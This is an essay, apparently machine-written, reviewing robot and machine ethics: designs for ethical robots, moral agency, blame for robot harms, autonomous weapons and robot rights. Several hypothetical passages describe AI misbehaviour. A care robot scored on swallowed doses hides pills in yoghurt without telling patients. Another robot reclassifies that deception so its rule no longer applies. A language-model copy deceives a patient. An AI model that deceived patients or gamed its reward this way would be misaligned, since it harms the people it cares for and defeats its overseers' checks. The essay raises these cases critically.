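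The robot's description of its situation may be false or leave out what matters. According to *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, systems proposed for ethical robots have assumed that the robot already has the morally relevant details, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. A care robot would have to work out whether a patient who turns away is refusing the tablet or falling asleep. Bringsjord's robots need this information too, because a proof about a refusal is useless if the patient didn't refuse.

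A robot also cannot choose an action it never generates, such as asking the patient why.

Bench-Capon points out that life is seldom as predictable as chess, where the moves are known and the opponent wants to win. In his version of the fable, the ant decides whether to share its food by looking ahead through a diagram of possible events. If the grasshopper turns up with a gun, which is not in the diagram, the ant refuses and gets shot. For uncertain cases, he also discusses a proposal from the philosopher John Horty, under which an action is right unless some alternative is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. This does not help the care robot much. Waiting scores 5 if the patient stays well and −40 if the patient falls ill, while calling the nurse scores −2 either way. Neither option dominates the other, so both count as right and the robot still has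 to choose between them.

Even when a robot predicts well, its behaviour depends heavily on how it evaluates the predicted results. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the results of each action. In a thought experiment for such a robot, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible moves. The danger scale runs from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).

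| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Slow collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

A robot that considers only the person's safety will rightly bump into them to prevent the fall. Suppose the designer also gives the robot's own safety a weight w. The collision then scores 4 + 4w and standing still scores 10. The robot picks the lower score, so it lets the person fall once w exceeds 1.5, with no other change to the program. If somebody reversed the sign of the evaluation, the same engine would look for the most harmful move.

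The Robohub article presents consequentialist ethics as practical to build and rule-based or virtue ethics as much harder, while Bench-Capon thinks rules are the easiest to build. These views probably differ because they concern different machines. In a software market, the designer can list every move and delete the illegal ones, but a robot moving among people has to predict the effects of a movement before it can tell whether the movement would break a rule against harm.

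### Learning like a child

In a bottom-up approach, Tzafestas writes, the robot perceives its surroundings, plans its actions from what it senses and then acts. Its designers use prior knowledge only to specify the task. This description would also fit a robot learning to stack boxes. The only ethical content comes a few sentences later, when he says that the robot typically builds its morality as children develop a conscience. For a full discussion, he refers readers to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines* and to an earlier article they wrote with Iva Smit. He had already used the comparison with children in the textbook, where he opens the first chapter with a saying he credits to Aristotle, that the best way to teach morality is to make it a habit for children.

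"Typically" is too strong, since he names no robot that has done this. The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks, because children care what their parents think of them and know what it is like to be hurt or lied to, while a robot gets examples and corrections, or a score. If a care robot is scored on the number of doses its patients swallow, it may well learn to hide the pills in yoghurt without telling them.

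Learning has a clear advantage over rules. Experienced nurses can tell a frightened patient from a stubborn one, but most of them could not write down how. A robot might learn some of this skill from thousands of examples, even though no programmer could have specified it.

But a learned fault is hard to find. When a programmed robot deceives a patient, an engineer can look for the missing rule. Suppose instead that a robot learns from the records of a ward where nurses gave in to refusals at the end of the night shift because they were tired. It learns to accept refusals at six in the morning. Each decision looks like respect for the patient, so nobody will notice the fault until someone compares refusals at different hours. To catch such faults, testers have to guess which details might wrongly affect the robot's decisions, such as the time or the patient's accent, and test it on pairs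 of cases that differ only in one of them. The Andersons' robot Nao partly avoids the problem because its program learned from cases but produced a rule that people could read.

### Combining rules with learning

Tzafestas concludes that a robot needs both top-down and bottom-up approaches to learn ethics. His sentence on the hybrid approach gives no design, and the textbook's table of contents lists no section on it. He could have used an example like the care robot. Suppose, as before, that a rule forbids hiding the drug and a calculation then favours waiting over calling the nurse.

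The design so far combines two theories but is entirely top-down. It becomes a hybrid when the robot learns some of the figures, for instance by recording how often patients who refuse a particular drug become ill. If experience raises the estimated risk from 10% to 20%, the score for waiting falls from 0.5 to −4, below the −2 for calling the nurse, so the robot calls. The robot will not hide the drug however far the estimates drift, because the rule does not depend on them. The best argument for a hybrid, which Tzafestas unfortunately does not make, is that learning can improve the robot's judgement while the rules limit the damage bad learning can do.

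A rule against deception limits a hybrid robot only if the robot continues to recognise deception. A robot that also learns how to classify its actions might start treating hiding a crushed tablet in yoghurt as preparing food. The rule would still be in the program, but it would no longer prevent that deception. Designers of a hybrid therefore have to decide which parts may learn, and the part that detects deception is a poor candidate.

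### The missing virtue robot

The textbook's chapter on method has sections on deontological and consequentialist robots but none on virtue ethics, even though Tzafestas lists virtue theory first among his seven theories. Bench-Capon found the same gap among working systems.

Bench-Capon proposes to fill this gap by treating virtues and vices as preferences between needs, using Maslow's hierarchy. An agent is selfish if it puts its own higher-level needs before someone else's more basic ones, and altruistic if it does the reverse. To decide, the agent builds arguments for and against each action based on the needs it would serve or harm. It then looks for objections to those arguments, and its preferences between needs determine which arguments win.

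People can give the agent arguments that it could not have produced itself. A nurse could tell the care robot that the day shift had already given the patient the drug, which would defeat the argument for offering it again. But a visitor could lie to the robot, so it needs some way of deciding whom to believe. The agent can also defend its choice by naming the values it put first, which people will find easier to judge than a report that it maximised expected utility.

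This design is promising for a care home, but it captures only part of what virtue involves. Bench-Capon concedes that it somewhat resembles consequentialism, and the designer supplies the virtues, so the robot does not acquire a character through practice. In the case of the refused dose, a robot that followed the hierarchy alone might hide the drug, because health is a more basic need than respect. To prevent this, the designer would have to add honesty as a separate virtue and rank it high.

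Tzafestas asks which theory is most appropriate in each case but does not answer. Bench-Capon bases the choice on how well the designer can describe the robot's world. He recommends rule-based ethics for small, well-defined systems, consequentialism for larger ones that are still well defined, and virtue ethics where the designer cannot foresee what will happen. By that test, rules could be enough for a machine that only dispenses tablets but not for a robot that talks to patients.

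### Constitutions in plain English

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues could assume that no machine would work directly from rules in ordinary English and that someone would have to translate them into logic first. Language models can work from English directly, and developers now train or instruct them with written codes of conduct, often called constitutions.

Google DeepMind applied the idea to robots in 2025. Its ASIMOV benchmark tests whether the models that control robots can recognise dangerous or undesirable actions, using scenarios based on images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. The researchers also had models generate constitutions from such data and amend the rules to make them more nuanced. With the best of these constitutions, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no constitution. Disagreement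 in about one case in six would still be far too much for a robot in charge of medicines. This is a kind of hybrid that Tzafestas' scheme does not cover, because the rules themselves come from the data. Engineers can still read the rules and remove bad ones.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models depends more on character. It says that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, but it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. These serve the same purpose as the care robot's rule against hiding drugs. Claude learns from the document in training, so this approach is also a hybrid, and it comes closer than Bench-Capon's design to the virtue section that Tzafestas' chapter lacks. But neither constitution satisfies Bringsjord's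 third condition. A language model can explain in English why an action was permissible, but the explanation is not a proof and may not describe how the model reached its decision.

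## Judging a robot's moral agency and who answers for its acts

A care robot can follow its rules perfectly and still leave a patient seriously ill, and the patient's family will want to know who is to blame. Tzafestas approaches the question through three levels of robot morality, which he takes from Wallach and Allen:

- Operational morality: the robot's designer and user bear all the moral responsibility.
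- Functional morality: the robot can make moral judgements without top-down instructions from humans, and its designers can no longer predict its actions or their consequences.
- Full morality: the robot is so intelligent that it chooses its actions entirely on its own, which makes it fully responsible for them.

He does not say who is responsible for a functional robot. This is a serious omission, because most of the hard cases fall there.

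A robot's level of moral agency depends on its autonomy, meaning how much it does without human direction, and its ethical sensitivity, meaning how far moral considerations affect what it does. In the textbook, Tzafestas writes that a robot is autonomous only relative to particular goals and tasks. A care robot might navigate a corridor by itself but not decide a medication dose. He also writes that the more autonomy a robot has, the more ethical sensitivity it needs.

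A robot with more autonomy may not have more ethical sensitivity. Wallach and Allen credit an autopilot with some functional morality because it flies the plane by itself, although it has very little ethical sensitivity. Decision-support software can have more ethical sensitivity but little autonomy. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) mentions a program that assists with informed consent but leaves the decision to the medical staff. High autonomy with low sensitivity is the worrying combination, as in a robot that roams a ward alone at night and cannot recognize a patient's refusal.

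### Does a functional robot have to be unpredictable?

Tzafestas makes unpredictability part of the definition of functional morality, while Wallach gives it as the reason machines will need functional morality. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach writes that a machine can be operationally moral as long as its designers can predict every situation it will meet. Once they cannot, the machine will have to process "an array of moral considerations" when it selects an action.

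Wallach's version is better. A loose wire also makes a care robot unpredictable, but it doesn't make the robot more moral. Conversely, the robot with the consequence engine follows harm-minimising rules that its programmers fixed in advance, yet its co-creator Alan Winfield argues on Robohub that it reasons about ethics. Tzafestas' definition also oddly implies that engineers would lower a robot's level of morality if they tested it thoroughly enough to predict its behaviour.

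In his textbook, Tzafestas places Asimov's robots at the functional level, which does not fit the definition because they obey laws that humans programmed from the top down. He also warns that a robot is not an independent agent merely because its designers cannot foresee the results of its operations.

A rival scale by the philosopher James Moor does not include prediction. As Robohub summarises it, any machine whose use has ethical consequences is an ethical impact agent, even a knife. Implicit ethical agents are designed to avoid harm, like the blunt knife on an airline tray. Explicit ethical agents can reason about ethics, and full ethical agents can also justify their judgements. Winfield puts his robot in the explicit category and says the only full agents we know are adult humans of sound mind. Moor's categories describe what a machine can do and don't settle who should be liable when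 it goes wrong.

### Placing a robot on the scale

The philosopher John Sullins offers a test that a designer can apply more directly. Tzafestas reports its three questions, which are whether the robot is significantly autonomous, whether its behaviour is intentional, and whether it is in a position of responsibility. Sullins does not require a robot to have a mind for its behaviour to count as intentional. According to St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a robot meets this second condition if observers cannot explain what it does without ascribing moral dispositions to it.

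Sullins' questions establish whether a robot is a moral agent, not which of the three levels it has reached. A designer could adapt them as follows:

1. Take one task at a time and ask whether a person directs the robot or approves each action. If so, the robot is operational for that task.
2. If not, ask whether moral considerations change what the robot does. The more of them it can recognise and weigh, the further it is into the functional level.
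3. Ask what the robot's role obliges it to do for other people, and whether it understands those duties and could answer for neglecting them. Only then is it a candidate for full morality.

The da Vinci surgical robot does not pass the first step of the assessment, because a surgeon steers its instruments from a console. Tzafestas explains that if a patient is injured, the law compares the surgeon's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same situation. If the robot's arm jerked, the manufacturer or the hospital's maintenance might be at fault. If a later model stitched wounds by itself, that task would need its own assessment.

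Self-driving cars are harder to classify. A car that keeps its lane while a driver supervises has operational morality. A driverless car is autonomous, and its passengers depend on it, so it has a role with duties. But an engineer can explain why it brakes for a pedestrian by describing its sensors and software, without mentioning any wish to spare them. The driverless car therefore belongs near the autopilot, at the low end of functional morality, and cannot be held responsible for a crash.

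Some of a robot's apparent moral choices are really made by its manufacturer. St Amant and colleagues cite a 2016 report in which a Mercedes manager said the company's autonomous cars would save a passenger over a pedestrian if they had to choose. A company that sets such a policy has made the decision itself, possibly years before the crash. Tzafestas asks whether liability should fall on the manufacturers, the people who made the hardware or software, or even another car that sent a faulty signal. He doesn't answer, but a car cannot pay damages, so liability for the signal would fall on the people responsible for that car.

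### The responsibility gap

Tzafestas' remarks on responsibility are in tension. By his definition, a fully moral robot is responsible for its own acts. Yet in the review he also quotes the view that "Whoever owns and operates a robot is responsible for what he does", and in the textbook he doubts that anyone could specify ethics precisely enough to embed it fully. He credits the quotation to Roger Moore, but the web page he cites appears to belong to Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, who has long defended this position.

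The remarks are compatible if owners answer for present robots and full morality remains hypothetical. A robot that learned its morals would also not need anyone to write them down. Tzafestas' argument is weak where it moves from choosing autonomously to being fully responsible. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, an agent is accountable for a morally significant act if it is the source of the act, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. A robot that hides a drug in yoghurt is accountable for a deception, but it may not be responsible, because it may not understand what deceiving someone means.

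Even if a robot were fully responsible for its acts, its owner could still be liable, just as a hospital can be liable for what its nurses do although they are responsible adults.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they can control. The programmer of a learning robot cannot foresee everything it will do or test every behaviour it might acquire. If it harms someone, and nobody programmed it to, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Matthias suggested insurance, so that the people involved would share the cost.

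In Tzafestas' summary, Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini replied that roboticists are not free of all responsibility just because they lack full control over the causes of a robot's actions, and that existing legal principles can fill the gap in responsibility. Parents, for example, can be liable for damage their child does if they failed to supervise the child properly, even if they did not cause or foresee the damage. Asaro makes a similar argument from the law on faulty products. A manufacturer that knew of a danger may be guilty of failing to warn its customers, and one that overlooked an obvious danger may have failed to take proper care.

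This reply handles many cases well. The robot that learned from tired nurses to accept refusals at six in the morning surprised its makers, but they could have compared its decisions at different hours. A court could find them careless for not doing so. It is less clear who should carry out such checks. Tzafestas reports Michael Decker's conclusion that a robot's owner should be responsible for its learning. That is reasonable for a care home that trains a robot on its own records, but harsh on a patient who bought one to use at home.

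Some harms will still occur that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. Insurance can compensate the victims, but it cannot give them anyone to blame. Criminal law cannot either, because, as Asaro points out, only a moral agent can commit a crime or reform after punishment. The remaining responsibility gap is therefore mostly about blame, and it is narrower than Matthias thought.

### Robots in war

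The question of who is to blame matters most for robots built to kill. Tzafestas reports that supporters of military robots expect them to save soldiers' lives and clear roadside bombs. They also expect autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who may overreact out of anger, fatigue or a desire for revenge. Opponents want a complete ban on autonomous lethal robots because they think no controls on them could be satisfactory.

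When Tzafestas wrote, a human operator still decided whether to fire, though Tzafestas saw the gap between human and autonomous firing narrowing. An autonomous robot would have to satisfy two rules in particular: discrimination, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

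He judged that robots were still far from being able to tell lawful from unlawful targets, even at close range. He thought better cameras would solve only part of the problem, because the law has no clear definition of a civilian. He says that the 1949 Geneva Convention, which he misdates to 1944, leaves the definition to common sense, and that a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is not an active combatant. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his goats is a civilian under that protocol, but he may look like a fighter.

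Even an accurate robot could make many fatal mistakes. Suppose 2,000 men live in a town, 100 of them are fighters, and a robot classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It would mark 95 fighters as targets, but also 95 civilians (5% of 1,900), so half of its targets would be civilians.

Proportionality is harder still to program. A robot might estimate how many people a strike would kill, but the value of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plans, and there is no common unit for weighing that value against lives. St Amant and colleagues, who work at the US Army Research Laboratory, acknowledge that the rule leaves much open to interpretation. The army teaches soldiers to check first whether an action breaks any rules, such as the absolute ban on torture, and then whether its bad effects outweigh the good. A care robot that rules out deception before comparing benefits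 follows the same order. Soldiers must also check the circumstances, and their judgement is hardest to replace at this third step.

Tzafestas gives three objections to autonomous weapons, and better technology could answer only one of them. Engineers might someday disprove the claim that nobody can program the laws of war. The other two objections are that it is wrong in itself to take humans out of the decision to fire, and that robots lower the barriers to war because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers has less reason to avoid fighting. Both would apply even to a flawless robot. The last seems the strongest, though it also counts against drones that humans fly from a distance.

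Tzafestas lists the designer, the manufacturer, the robot's controller, the military commander, the head of government and the robot itself as possible culprits for an unlawful killing, and doesn't choose among them. Marino and Tamburrini's solution works less well here than in a hospital, because families in a war zone can rarely sue a foreign manufacturer and compensation is a poor response to a war crime. St Amant and colleagues propose tracing each robot's behaviour back to the humans who designed, programmed and deployed it. Armies would need to set this up before a robot goes into action and name the person responsible for each decision.

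In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called on governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The laws of war already apply to the people who deploy robots, whether or not governments agree on such a treaty.

### The case against artificial moral agents

If people are always responsible for what robots do, engineers may have no good reason to build artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject every reason that machine ethicists have given for building them.

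They deny that such machines are inevitable. A machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role, as a therapy dog does in a care home. Their best example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator makes the decisions. They also deny that preventing harm requires moral reasoning, since lawnmowers have guards and lifts have door sensors, yet nobody calls these machines moral. Engineers who only want safe robots should call them safe, because calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

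Others argue that complex robots need moral competence because nobody can predict what they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we can restrict where such robots work. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but its unexpected moves hurt no one. They add that it is inconsistent to promote moral machines both as trustworthy and as a remedy for unpredictability.

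Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are equally sceptical about robots that refuse immoral requests or reason about morality better than we do. Suppose a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, and the car's breathalyser stops the engine. It is far from obvious that stopping it was right. Building a better moral reasoner would require an agreed standard of moral truth, which we lack, and people who left moral decisions to machines might lose the skill of making them. They conclude by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

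Wallach would reply that safety itself eventually requires moral reasoning. *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, in Philosophy Now, argues that we must either build moral decision-making into autonomous robots or stop extending them to more activities, including weapons and service work. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably accept the second option, at least for some activities.

Corti can leave the decision to an operator because one is always on the line, but a care robot may be alone with a patient. If the patient refuses a dose, the robot has to do something, and always calling the nurse would take the nurse away from others. The Andersons' robot Nao responds to how much harm a missed dose could do, whereas a guard on a lawnmower works the same way for everyone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that "moral agent" is a misleading name for such a machine, but they are less convincing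 when they say that ethical reasoning adds no important function.

Graff (2024) takes a middle position in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, arguing that machines are unlikely to achieve full moral competence but may be feasible as moral agents in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity matters less. These areas might include dispensing medicine under a hospital's rules, but would not include comforting a dying patient.

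### Are current AI systems moral agents?

Language models have made ethical sensitivity much easier to build. A current model can recognise that crushing a tablet someone has refused into their yoghurt is deceptive, even if nobody has written a rule for that case. Philosophers disagree about how much this shows about moral agency.

*Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes purely functional criteria for artificial moral agents based on language models. One is functional autonomy, the practical ability to perform complex moral tasks and adapt to new situations without constant human oversight. A model could have this without free will. Another, which the paper treats as an aspiration, is moral imagination. Its example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape despite being raised to believe this is wrong, whereas a robot that only applied its society's rules would have turned the man in.

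Many philosophers reply that a machine without consciousness cannot be a moral agent, however well it performs. Semler (2025) disagrees in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defining a moral agent as, roughly, an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. According to Semler, this requires the capacity for action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, but none of these requires subjective experience.

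Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and depends on how these states work together to produce behaviour. They need not feel like anything. For example, believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, even when the belief makes you pack a passport, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not either.

Semler does not conclude that existing AI systems are moral agents. A lack of consciousness would not disqualify a language model, but using moral words correctly may not be enough to possess moral concepts. An agent must at least be able to tell moral rules from mere conventions and apply its concepts in sophisticated ways, much as humans do.

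St Amant and colleagues raise two other obstacles. Robots do not care what happens, and a man who understood right and wrong but could not care about anything would alarm us, however well he had behaved. It is also hard to identify which robot acted. A robot accused of harming a patient might be one of many exact copies, or might have received new software since. The problem is worse for language models, because thousands of copies of one model can run at once. If one copy deceives a patient, it is unclear whether the culprit is that copy, the model or a version that its developer has already replaced.

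The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to the point about caring. Guilt helps people correct their mistakes, since blame prompts them to revise how they see a situation. A future robot could have "machine guilt", an internal state with the same function, and punishing the robot might then make sense. St Amant and colleagues would probably object that imitating concern is different from having it. For now, a developer who finds a fault retrains the model, which looks more like repair than punishment. None of this work justifies a hospital blaming its robot instead of itself.

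### Robot rights

Babies and animals deserve protection but aren't responsible for their acts, which makes them moral patients but not moral agents. Robot rights are therefore a separate question from robot responsibility. Tzafestas discusses robot rights briefly, writing that present-day robots may not deserve them but that many thinkers believe future robots might. He mentions the rights to be paid, to vote and to be protected as humans are.

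These rights need different justifications. Protection from cruelty makes sense for anything that can suffer, but a vote makes sense only for someone who can form political judgements. Two of the three opinions Tzafestas reprints mostly concern protection. The roboticist Ray Jarvis would extend rights to a machine that felt pain or knew it was a slave, and Jo Bell, an animal-rights campaigner, would extend some rights to machines that could think and feel. The ethicist Simon Longstaff is more doubtful, because machines would never have to overcome instinct and desire as humans do. That might justify withholding praise from a generous robot, but it does not justify letting people hurt a robot that feels pain.

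As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise her view, Bryson thinks robots should remain in the service of their users and designers should avoid making them moral agents. She holds that people are responsible for what robots are capable of because people own them. This is good advice as long as designers can follow it, but it does not cover what we would owe to a robot that somebody had made capable of suffering anyway, perhaps by accident.

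Tzafestas forecast that robots would match humans by 2040 and surpass them soon afterwards. For intellectual work, that date already looks too late. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the best public models succeeded about half the time on some tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.
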